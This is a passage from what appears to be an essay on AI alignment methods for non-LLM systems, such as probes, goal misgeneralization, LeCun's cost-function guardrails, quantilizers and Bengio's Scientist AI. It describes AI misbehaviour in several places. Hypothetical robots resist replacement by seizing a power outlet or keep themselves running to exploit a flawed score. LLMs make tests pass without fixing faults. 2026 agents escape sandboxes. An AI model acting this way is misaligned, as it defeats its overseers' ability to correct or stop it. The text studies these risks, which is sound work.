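Commenters objected to the sharp line between LLMs and everything else. One argued that engineers can add new kinds of layers to a transformer and later remove the old ones, with no clear point at which it stops being a transformer. Another pointed out that most alignment methods require only that a system learns, and that methods for containing an AI often require only that it is a program running on a computer. If designs change this gradually, researchers can rerun each method whenever a layer changes. If a lie detector caught 95% of planted lies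 in one version and 70% in the next, they would know that it had started to fail and which change was responsible.

### A plan inside a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error from a reward. It was not trained on human text and had no built-in world model or planning procedure.

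Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. The team read them with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation g by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₃₂g₃₂

The probe computes one such score for each possible answer and outputs the answer with the highest score. This probe predicted whether a box would later leave the square and, if so, whether it would go up, down, left or right. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. With five answers, a probe has only 160 weights, too few to learn much Sokoban by itself. To check this, the team gave the same kind of probe the board instead of the activations, and it did far worse.

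Across the whole board, the probes' outputs formed paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The network sometimes replaced a route that didn't work with a longer one. When the team made the network stand still for five moves before playing, its plans improved.

A probe can also find information that a network never uses, so the team changed the plans to test whether the network used them. Adding the probe's weights for an answer to the network's activations raises the probe's score for that answer. The team built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

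| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's path, using the probe's weights | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| The player's path, using random weights | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| A box's path, using the probe's weights | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| A box's path, using random weights | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The results varied widely from one draw of random weights to the next, so those averages are rough. Even so, the probes had evidently found something the network uses to choose its moves.

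In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. The network stores future moves in particular channels, and its weights encode part of a world model: how each move changes a position. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over.

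The most useful lesson for safety work is that a system can learn to plan without a planning module, so a developer who says a design doesn't plan should have to check. But Sokoban is an easy case for a probe. The network's layers have the same grid as the board, and the researchers could guess which concepts a player would need, whereas nobody can list in advance all the concepts a dangerous plan might involve.

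### Chess ideas that people didn't have

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the self-taught chess program AlphaZero for concepts that nobody had named.

1. They recorded the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position and the lines it rejected.
2. They searched for a direction in its activations, with as few nonzero weights as possible, along which the positions in the chosen line scored higher than those in the rejected ones.
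3. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that scored high in that direction. If it then chose the later version's moves in new positions of the same kind, they kept the direction.
4. They dropped directions that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games.

The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 out of every 1,000 survived.

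Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis, and attempted new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. Each player saw only 12 to 16 puzzles at a time. Together they solved about 13 of 52 before studying the analysis and 24 of 52 afterwards. The second set may have been easier, and there was no control group. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the analysis but missed it in a related puzzle afterwards. The researchers concluded that he probably hadn't learned the concept, which involved valuing space over material.

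People can sometimes learn an idea from a network that never imitated them. With AlphaZero, this required a formal game, a record of the moves the network had considered, and some of the best players in the world. A safety team examining a system that is better than people at biology might have none of these.

### What happened with JEPA

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines V-JEPA 2, the video system that controlled the robot arms. The paper's results are among the most directly relevant to LeCun's proposal. One of the senior researchers on the paper was Michael Rabbat, now of AMI Labs.

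The team showed the network pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, in which an object might vanish or a cube might turn into a cone. Linear probes on the early layers did little better than chance at telling the two apart. About a third of the way through the network, their accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%. The information then faded toward the output, so probing only the last layer would have underestimated how much of it the network contained.

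The researchers also tied the ability to a particular part of the computation by interfering with the network at the depth where the jump occurred. When they stopped it from relating moments close together in time, accuracy on the videos fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy on ordinary image recognition fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%.

Steering works well on LLMs but largely failed on V-JEPA 2. Researchers can often change an LLM's behaviour, even its refusal to answer harmful requests, by adding a single direction to its activations. When Joseph and colleagues tried to change the direction in which V-JEPA 2 represented a ball as moving, using a single probe's direction left an error of more than 80°, compared with an average of 90° for random guessing. They got the error below 0.5° only by adjusting all the dozens of directions that their probes had found. They measured this error with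 a probe and did not test whether the change affected V-JEPA 2's predictions or behaviour.

The network also stored motion almost entirely separately from its judgement of what was possible, so anyone who wants to know whether it "understands motion" would have to check each use separately. This makes it less likely that a simple dictionary could translate other networks into English, though a translator might still learn the more complicated code.

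*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) seems to contradict the result on steering, but it used the same probe to find the steering direction and to score the result. Alam used this single direction to make a different video network classify every test video as impossible, or every one as possible. Adding enough of a probe's own weights to its input will always change its answer. He also found that changes after the fifth layer had no effect, which was inevitable because the probe read the fifth layer. The probe was only 70% accurate before any steering.

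A more basic problem with inspecting JEPA, which Liu (2026) points out in *Probing the Latent World*, is that it has no built-in way to turn its representations back into anything visible, whereas a system that generates video produces pictures people can check. Liu converted V-JEPA 2's representations into a small set of symbols, each able to carry up to 3 bits. The symbols carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits about which of two kinds of action a video showed. This was statistically significant but far too little for an inspector to rely on.

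*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains that a probe with several layers can find information that a linear probe misses, but makes it harder to tell whether the network or the probe computed the answer. The control from the Sokoban study, which applies the same probe to the raw input, helps with this. If the probe does nearly as well there, it has revealed little about the network.

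### Finding concepts without naming them first

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break activations down into separate concepts, which people then try to name. It is useful because networks represent more concepts than a layer has numbers (researchers call this superposition), so each number mixes parts of several concepts.

The autoencoder turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers, the code, and rebuilds an approximation x̂ from it. *Position* (2025) gives a common version of the training, which minimizes

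(size of x − x̂)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the numbers in the code)

The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards a code in which almost every number is zero. A larger λ leaves fewer nonzero numbers in the code.

Suppose a layer has two numbers but has to represent three concepts, which point in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (−1, 1.74) is twice the second direction, so its code is (0, 2, 0). The code (1, 3, 1) rebuilds it just as well, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. But the numbers in that code add up to 5, while those in the first add up to 2, so the penalty favours the first, simpler code.

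These methods don't require text. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found meaningful features in networks that process images. It also used features from a diffusion model, an image generator that works very differently from an LLM, to change the images it produced.

These methods have been harder to apply to robots. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that researchers have to judge a change by letting the robot act, since each movement alters what it sees next. It also cites a group that had to process each token separately to keep the robot's actions accurate. Probes can also detect information that a robot isn't using much. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that when the camera image already shows which task to do, the wording of the instruction has less effect on the robot,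 yet a linear probe can still easily read the instruction from its activations.

These robots take instructions in words, so they are better evidence about hybrids than about a planner with no language. In November 2026, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* applied the method to robots' task failures, which is closer to what a safety team would need than a list of concepts.

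### Goals that a system learns by mistake

A system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The reward was 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the network usually ran past it to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

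They called this goal misgeneralization, which happens when a system keeps its abilities in situations unlike its training but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. In an ordinary failure, the network would have lost its abilities and fallen into a pit. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other.

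The score alone can be misleading because a system with the wrong goal can pass the test by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the network got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline network got it in 55.5% because the coin often lies on the way. Anyone running such a test needs to know how often these accidental passes would occur.

Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, the network needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening the chests. The researchers trained it with few keys and many chests, then tested it with many keys and few chests. It routinely collected all the keys first, although the extra ones were useless.

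 The keys had turned from a means into an end.

A little variety in training can help a lot. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the network kept relying on location until the goal's position varied quite widely, so developers can't assume that the same amount of variety will always be enough.

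In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues looked for a method that would find the right cases by itself. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.999. Training that stops within 1% of the best possible score could therefore end with either this mouse or one that goes to the cheese wherever it is.

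Their solution uses regret, the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the score the mouse gets. A second program picks the mazes with the highest regret. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in the ordinary mazes and up to 1 in the unusual one, so the program keeps giving it mazes like that until it learns to look for the cheese. The researchers proved that ideal training of this kind prevents the failure within the set of mazes the program can produce. In experiments, the available versions did better than ordinary training but still sometimes produced a mouse with the wrong goal.

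The proof also assumes that developers can create the unusual cases and that the reward is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a learned world model could generate these cases. This would suit LeCun's design, provided the model is accurate in situations it has rarely seen.

These experiments all used small networks that learned from reward without any text, so the finding doesn't depend on LLMs. It should apply to any system that learns what to pursue from examples in which two goals coincide, which would include brain-like AGI and the trainable critic in LeCun's design.

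### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

In reward hacking, the reward itself is wrong, and the system learns exactly the behavior that earns it. Examples include the racing boats that circled for points and an LLM that makes a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. The systems controlling the boats didn't use language, so this problem too is not limited to LLMs.

The basic check is a second measurement that isn't used in training. Suppose a company rewards a cleaning robot for removing the crumbs its camera can see. Over a month of training, the number of visible crumbs falls from 50 to 5. If a person who lifts the rug finds the other 45, the robot has learned to hide them. The check works whether the robot runs on an LLM, a JEPA planner or handwritten rules, but only if someone thinks to look under the rug.

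The Alignment Forum post proposes giving a new kind of system tasks with deliberate loopholes and watching what it does, as researchers already do with LLMs. Some LLM findings will carry over less well. For instance, training an LLM on documents about reward hacking can make it cheat more, but this doesn't apply to a system that can't read.

### Debate

Debate is a way to supervise a system that knows more than its judge. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. Supporters of debate hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, in which case training the debaters to win would also train them to be honest.

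OpenAI researchers tried debate without language in 2018. The judge was a network that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59% of the time. When two debaters argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal pixels, it was right 89% of the time. But the debaters could not lie about the pixels, and judging a digit is much simpler than judging a plan for running a factory.

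Debate doesn't require an LLM, but the judge must be able to check the evidence. A JEPA planner's only evidence would be its predicted states, which are lists of numbers. A judge couldn't evaluate a debate between two such planners until someone found a reliable way to turn those numbers into pictures or statements.

### Theory that names no architecture

Some safety arguments don't depend on how a system works. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as gaining resources or staying switched on. A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off without resisting or deceiving them. If instrumental convergence holds, most goals won't make a system corrigible by default.

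In a toy case, an agent that stays on can choose among three end states, while an agent that someone switches off reaches only one. Give each of the four end states a random reward from the same range. Each is equally likely to have the highest, so staying on is best three times in four. If the agent could reach n end states by staying on, the probability would be

n / (n + 1)

With 99 end states it is 99%. Nothing in the calculation refers to a fear of death or to a neural network.

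Designers could give the agent a bonus for being off, but it would then usually switch itself off instead of working. If rewards range evenly from 0 to 1, a bonus of 0.5 makes being off the best outcome 73% of the time. Designers could instead make the reward for being off exactly equal to what the agent would gain by staying on. The agent would then have no reason to resist being switched off, but it would also have no reason to keep its off switch working.

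The argument's weak point is that it assumes a random reward, whereas developers choose rewards and training data and discard systems that behave badly. The CoinRun network would never resist being switched off, because its world contains no off switch. The result shows only that a developer needs a reason to expect a system to accept being switched off, and three in four is not an estimate for any real system.

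Nicholas Decker's complaint that alignment researchers lack contact with the actual machine applies most to theory. A theorist can spend ten years on a problem that no real system will ever have, without any test that would reveal this. This is a good reason not to fund theory alone, and the same reasoning applies to formal proof when nobody can state precisely what to prove.

But theory has had some experimental feedback. The game with keys and chests came from a suggestion made in 2019, and one of the mazes came from an idea published in 2020. Langosco and colleagues built both and saw the predicted mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues went further by proving a result and then measuring how far real training fell short of it. Work on corrigibility has had less experimental feedback because the systems it is mainly about don't exist yet. A theorist is a better bet if she can name a small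 experiment that could show her theory is wrong.

### Ranking the methods

The methods below are ranked by the strength of the evidence for them outside LLMs, not by usefulness. The ranking omits instrumental convergence and corrigibility because their arguments never depended on LLMs, and it is uncertain instead whether their assumptions fit real systems.

| Rank | Method | Evidence outside LLMs | Main weakness |
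|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear probes | Plans in Sokoban (Bush and colleagues), physics in V-JEPA 2 (Joseph and colleagues) | They find only what someone looks for |
| 2 | Varied training against wrong goals | Several studies of games, including Langosco and colleagues | Developers must be able to create the unusual cases |
| 3 | Hidden measurements against reward hacking | The problem occurs in game players as well as LLMs | Someone has to guess where the cheating will be |
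| 4 | Sparse autoencoders | Image networks and robots | The robots also use language |
| 5 | Steering with a single direction | Worked on Sokoban plans, failed on motion in V-JEPA 2 | May need dozens of directions |
| 6 | Debate | Handwritten digits | The debaters couldn't lie about the evidence |
| 7 | Translation into English, before-and-after comparison, honesty training | Proposals | No test yet on a design far from LLMs |

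A method that transfers widely can still do little good. Suppose the funder thinks 90% of the alternatives to LLMs would contain a large trained network that researchers could probe. Given her 33% chance that LLMs become AGI, probes would be usable in 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.9 = 93% of futures, compared with 32% for reading the chain of thought. If probes would expose a dangerous plan in 30% of the futures where they are usable, and readable reasoning would do so in 60%, then probes would work in 28% of all futures and readable reasoning in 19%. Her preference for probes depends on that 30%, which is an invented number, and the Sokoban network is the only system here in which anyone has found a whole plan and changed it. If the true figure were 15%, reading the chain of thought would be the better choice.

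## Aligning a system that plans with a world model

Yann LeCun thinks his design removes much of the safety problem before anyone needs a probe. His planner only searches for actions with a low predicted cost. He argues that if designers write their safety rules into the cost function, the planner has no way to prefer an unsafe action, so he calls such systems safe "by design".

### Guardrails in the cost function

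LeCun calls the approach objective-driven AI. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital…* quotes an August 2025 LinkedIn post in which he proposed hardwiring AI systems so that they can only pursue objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He considered submission to humans and empathy the two essential guardrails, but also wanted many simpler ones. The Decoder reports his examples, including "Don't run people over" and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. His company, AMI Labs, now also describes systems that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails".

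The simplest way to write this down is as a sum, where s stands for the states that the world model predicts:

total cost = T(s) + w₁G₁(s) + w₂G₂(s) + …

T is the penalty for doing the task badly or slowly, each G is the penalty for breaking one guardrail, and each w is a weight. Suppose a robot is slicing bread while someone stands beside it. Swinging the knife straight to the board has a penalty of 2, and taking a longer path has a penalty of 5. The robot takes the longer path if swinging near a person adds 10, but swings straight to the board if it adds only 1.

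Designers can avoid this kind of trade-off by making the guardrail an absolute limit, so that the planner discards every plan that would break it. But almost every movement near a person carries a small chance of an accident. A robot allowed no risk of an accident would stand still, so designers have to decide how much risk to accept.

The approach has an advantage over fine-tuning. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun complains that however many questions developers train an LLM to answer, they will always miss some. A planner checks its guardrails each time it chooses an action, including in situations that nobody trained it for.

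But that check applies only to the predicted cost. The robot will still cut someone if the world model fails to predict that she will step forward, or if the formula for "near a person" doesn't count a crouching child. The rule about knives is ordinary engineering, because a distance sensor can measure how close an arm is to a body. Engineers don't know how to write the two guardrails that LeCun considers essential, empathy and submission, because no sensor measures either one.

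The configurator is another weak point, because it can change the weights from task to task. A guardrail that nobody can edit still does nothing if its weight is zero, so the designers would also have to fix a minimum weight.

### What LeCun makes of the 2026 incidents

In October 2026 LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents in which AI agents escaped control, including the break-in at Hugging Face. He blamed people for poor oversight and design, saying that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible. LeCun added that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had said much the same that week, but as a reason to expect great harm.

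Better sandboxes would help, but LeCun also said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." If so, the agents pursued the stated objective by means their developers did not want, which is a common form of misalignment. A planner that minimizes a cost function would behave the same way if the function left something out. Engineers at a leading company built the sandboxes and still left gaps, so other guardrails may have gaps too.

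LeCun expects engineers to find such gaps and close them. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun told an event in Seoul on 12 October that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. LeCun also said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and take over. Aircraft became safe through repeated repair, but that method works only if people survive each failure and learn something from it that applies to the next aircraft.

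In the same talk, LeCun said that future robots should be able to predict what comes next and so do things they have never been trained to do. This would make them far more useful, but it would also put them in situations where nobody has checked that their cost function gives sensible values.

### Drives that work against control

Steven Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work, but he objects to one part of the design, the fixed intrinsic cost (Byrnes 2023, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*). LeCun had briefly suggested what this cost might contain. A robot could feel something like hunger when its battery runs low and something like pain when a force overloads its body. It could also be curious about new situations and find people's company and praise rewarding.

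Byrnes begins with hunger, pain and curiosity. Each gives the system a reason to gain control over its situation, through the instrumental convergence described earlier. A robot that avoids hunger has to consider that people might not recharge it. It could charm them into recharging it, or arrange to recharge itself without asking. It has similar reasons to stop depending on people if they might cause it pain or fail to give it anything new to explore.

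A small example shows how this could defeat a guardrail. Suppose an empty battery costs 10, and the robot predicts a 5% chance that its owners won't recharge it. Waiting for them has an expected cost of 0.5. Taking over a power outlet costs 0.2 in effort, so the robot takes it. The designers add a penalty of 1 for acting without permission. Taking the outlet now costs 1.2, so the robot waits. Later, the owners talk about replacing the robot, and the predicted chance that they won't recharge it rises to 20%. Waiting now costs 2, so the robot takes the outlet despite the penalty. The guardrail therefore fails when the owners want to switch the robot off, which is when they most need it to work.

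Byrnes doubts that leaving those drives out would work, because a system may need curiosity to learn at all. LeCun's account of curiosity supports him. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes a system that estimates how reliable its predictions are, tries the actions whose results are uncertain, and corrects its world model, much as babies throw toys off a high chair to watch them fall. A system without such a drive would keep the errors in its world model. Even removing all three drives would not be enough, because a goal like designing a better solar cell also gives a system reasons to acquire resources and stay switched on.

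Another possible remedy is to treat the system well. People also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and most of them make decent colleagues. Byrnes replies that most people also have separate drives towards kindness, friendship and following norms. A sociopath feels hunger but lacks the drive towards kindness, and may cooperate only as long as it benefits them. A well-treated robot could do the same unless its designers had made kindness a goal in itself.

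### A learned score for human happiness

LeCun does want to include kindness. His paper mentions perceiving joy in people nearby and finding their pain unpleasant, but doesn't explain how a cost function would do this. Byrnes therefore had to guess at a method, and said that LeCun might have another in mind:

1. A robot moves about at random and records video.
2. People rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether people nearby are joyful, whether the robot has human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain.
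3. A weighted average combines the ratings, with pain counting against the total.
4. A neural network learns to predict this average from the video.
5. The designers freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost, so that a higher score means a lower cost.

Byrnes then describes a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, so that they thank it deliriously for leaving the drip on. The people are joyful, close by, full of praise and free of pain, so the score could be nearly perfect. He thinks some failure of this general kind is fairly likely, and sees no strong reason to expect the design to prevent it. He doesn't claim that the robot would necessarily drug people, since most people don't seek out heroin even though they know it feels good.

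The learned score and the critic both have to generalize out of distribution. The score has to give sensible values for scenes unlike any the raters saw, and the critic, which learned from past costs, has to predict the score for plans unlike any the system has tried. A mistake in either could make a terrible plan look good, and perfecting one would not correct the other's mistakes.

The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for whatever gets the best result. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI enjoys films of happy people because its score doesn't distinguish them from real happy people. It starts making its own films and finds that certain odd textures raise the score higher than any real scene could. It then has a reason to keep the film running and to stop anyone from turning it off. Researchers find similar blind spots in image classifiers by searching for them, but in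 this example the AI does the searching and exploits errors in a network that is part of itself.

### One error in ten thousand

Suppose a planner compares 10,000 plans using a learned score that is exactly right for 9,999 of them. The best of those plans scores 9.8. The remaining plan is a disaster that should score −100, but its learned score is 10.5.

The planner picks the plan with the highest score, so it picks the disaster every time, while a robot that chose plans at random would pick it on average once in 10,000 choices. Yet the score is very accurate by the usual measures. Its average error is 110.5 / 10,000, or about 0.01, and a tester who checks 500 plans at random has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong.

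Errors in the other direction do much less harm. If the score gives a good plan −100, the planner just uses the next best one. The danger comes from overrated plans, and a planner that considers more possibilities is more likely to find one. If each plan independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being badly overrated, the risk grows like this:

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one is badly overrated |
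|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% |

V-JEPA 2 already compared thousands of candidate plans for every move. Because it repeatedly sampled new plans around the ones that scored best, it would move towards an overrated plan faster than random sampling would. The consequences were small because the robot arm it controlled could do little damage. A planner that could invent new technology would have far more ways to cause harm.

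The example assumes an extreme error. Many real errors are small, and a plan that the score slightly overrates may still be good, so designers can tolerate many such errors. But they need to know how bad the worst plan near the top of the list is, and they can't learn that from the average error.

### Reading the world model instead of the camera

One reader told Byrnes that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's representation of the scene rather than raw video, and that this representation might already distinguish a happy person from a film of one. Byrnes agreed that this could make the score's errors less serious, but thought both generalization problems would remain.

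It could also make the labels harder to get right, because raters would have to label a list of numbers they can't interpret. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the representation might emphasize either fact, depending on what the system is paying attention to.

Byrnes was also puzzled about how a fixed cost function could work with a world model that keeps learning. Suppose the 40th number in the representation rises when someone is in pain, and the cost function penalizes that rise. After another month of learning, the world model may store pain elsewhere and use the 40th number for the colour of the carpet, so the same cost function would penalize certain carpet colours instead of pain.

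Another commenter suggested training separate networks to translate the representations into readable text, and making the upper levels of the world model change slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years, so that people could keep up. That would protect the cost function, but a company would have to sell a system whose broad understanding of the world was up to five years old.

### Leventov's changes

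Roman Leventov proposed changes to the architecture in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). Leventov starts by defending mixed motives, arguing that people are often torn between selfish and social aims, and that a perfectly obedient robot could be dangerous in the hands of a bad owner.

His main addition is an Altruism Controller, which records how much of a plan's appeal usually comes from the social parts of the cost function and how much from the robot's own needs, such as power and resources. The normal balance depends on the level of planning. Saving energy may matter most when a robot opens a kitchen cabinet to look for a knife, but people's happiness should matter most when it plans a whole day. If a day's plan depends unusually heavily on the robot's own needs, or if the situation is new, the controller makes the system reconsider its plan or reconfigures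 the planner.

This might catch the robot that takes over the power outlet. It would probably miss the robot with the films, because the controller relies on the same happiness score that the films falsely raise, so it would rate watching the film as an exceptionally altruistic plan. Leventov acknowledges that the controller could fail and that the robot might tamper with it, but adds that other practical alignment methods offer no proof of safety either.

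His other proposal addresses the score itself by adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan shows sound reasoning in ethics, psychology, mathematics, game theory and other fields. He thinks an AI can't safely make people happy unless it shares their understanding of what happiness is and how to recognize it. He also lists serious difficulties: people disagree about these subjects, a network might not be able to learn them from examples, and the work might need to be on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

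Byrnes replied that he had no idea how to turn the proposal into code. Even if he ignored human disagreement and let only one person, Alice, decide what good philosophy or good physics looks like, he could not vaguely imagine the program. Leventov answered with another proposal, to train the planner on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" built from an LLM. This at least gives a programmer a place to start, but it also makes the safety of LeCun's system depend on the safety of an LLM, which LeCun had hoped to avoid.

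### Copying human social drives

Byrnes thinks the most promising source of a better cost function is the human brain. Something in it makes most people care about others, and he wants to find out how it works and write an equivalent for a machine. The cost function would then make the system value people's welfare for its own sake.

This is hard for the same reason as the 40th number. A child's brain has to learn the concept of a sad friend, and an innate drive somehow attaches to that concept. A programmer writing the cost function in advance would need to know how to attach it to concepts the machine hasn't learned yet.

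The best evidence that the problem can be solved is that kind people exist. In 2023 Byrnes claimed only that he had made more than zero progress. In December 2025 he was still calling for the subject to become a research field, in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. In July 2026 he published notes on alignment through human-like social drives. No one has yet produced a cost function that other researchers accept as safe for a machine with human-level ability.

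Byrnes himself raises the main objection, which is that kindness may depend on growing up with a human body, in a human community, at human speed. Developers can hardly arrange that for an AI. Human drives are also mixed, and people with all the normal ones still sometimes put themselves first, so a machine as kind as an ordinary person might not be safe if it had much more power than one.

He therefore wants this research to come before the rest of LeCun's programme. He compares the programme to a plan for breeding a new intelligent species that treats the species' attitude to people as a detail to work out later. If researchers finish everything else first, they could learn how to build a capable, selfish machine before anyone knows how to build a friendly one.

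### Leaving the objective uncertain

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that a machine should try to do what people want while remaining unsure what that is, rather than pursue a fixed objective. It would treat people's choices as evidence of what they want, so if someone reached for the off switch, the machine would have reason to think it was doing something they didn't want.

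Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it first asks its owner, and she knows whether the plan is good, she will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

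Russell and his colleagues proved the general result in what they called the off-switch game. If U is the unknown value of the plan and the owner always chooses correctly, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the average value of letting her decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The robot never does worse on average by letting her control the switch. This is a stronger reason to accept correction than a penalty that other terms in its objective can outweigh.

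But real owners make mistakes. If the owner wrongly stops 10% of good plans and allows 10% of bad ones, a robot that is 60% sure its plan is good should still ask, since asking is worth 4.6. Once it is more than about 95% sure, acting alone is worth more, so it has no reason to ask. It loses little by ignoring her if it is right, but it will also ignore her when it is confident and wrong, which is the main objection to Russell's approach.

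The proof also covers only a single choice, not years of learning from a person whose wishes change. It fits poorly with LeCun's paper, in which learning must never change the basic costs. A developer could reconcile the two by using a range of possible cost functions and asking a person whenever those functions rate a plan differently.

### Searching less hard

If the danger comes from picking the best plan, the planner could pick one that is merely good. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which ranks plans and chooses at random from the top fraction q. With q at 1%, a planner with 10,000 plans chooses among the best 100. In the earlier example, one of those 100 plans causes the disaster, so the risk of choosing it falls from 100% to 1%.

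More generally, Taylor showed that if picking at random from the original plans would cause some harm with probability p, a quantilizer causes it with probability at most p / q. Here the limit is 0.0001 / 0.01 = 1%. It holds even if nobody knows which plan is harmful or how the score went wrong.

A 1% risk per choice is still large for a machine that chooses often. A robot making 225 movements an hour would have a 90% chance of at least one disaster in the first hour. Raising q to 10% lowers the risk to 0.1% per choice and 20% per hour, but makes the robot worse at its work.

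The more basic objection is that a quantilizer needs a supply of plans that are mostly harmless and sometimes good. An LLM can supply such plans because it learned from what people write, and the penalty that keeps a tuned model close to its pretrained version works much like a quantilizer. A JEPA planner starts with random movements. If a task takes ten steps and a random movement has a 10% chance of being right at each step, only one plan in ten billion succeeds, so nearly all the plans in the top 1% would fail.

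Byrnes considers a related idea, a penalty for plans that take the system out of distribution. LeCun's theory of learning might offer a way to measure this, since he trains systems to assign low energy to familiar data and high energy to everything else. Byrnes sees some promise in this but doesn't know how to turn it into an alignment plan. The most obvious versions would stop the system from learning new things or doing research, which is what people would want such a system for.

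### Keeping the world model and removing the goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, would leave out the planner. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world without pursuing goals. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains that Bengio wants to train the system to assign probabilities to claims in natural language instead of predicting what a person would write next.

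The difference matters because an LLM may represent a fact internally and still output what some character in its training data would say. Bengio wants a system that people can ask how likely a statement is to be true, and that would have no preference about the answer.

Bengio's Scientist AI would not carry out tasks itself, so he would first use it as a guardrail for systems that do. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate was too high. LeCun's high-level guardrails lack a way to turn a phrase such as "harms a person" into a number, and the Scientist AI could provide one.

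In January, Bengio said his new research had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026). He had been one of the most worried people in the field, so the change is interesting, but he is judging his own project. Stronger evidence would be a demonstration that the probabilities stay accurate for plans chosen by a strong planner.

The main objection to relying on a guardrail is that it might not block every harmful plan. Suppose 100 of a planner's 10,000 plans are harmful and the guardrail blocks 99 of them. If the remaining one looks best for the task, the planner chooses it. Developers can reduce the danger by not training the planner against the guardrail, and by calling in a person after two or three blocked plans instead of letting the planner search for one that passes.

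A few lines of code can also turn a system without goals into an agent that pursues one. Someone could repeatedly ask the system which of 1,000 actions is most likely to make a company rich and carry out the action it picks, which would make Bengio's design the most valuable part of an ordinary agent.

### What to show before scaling up

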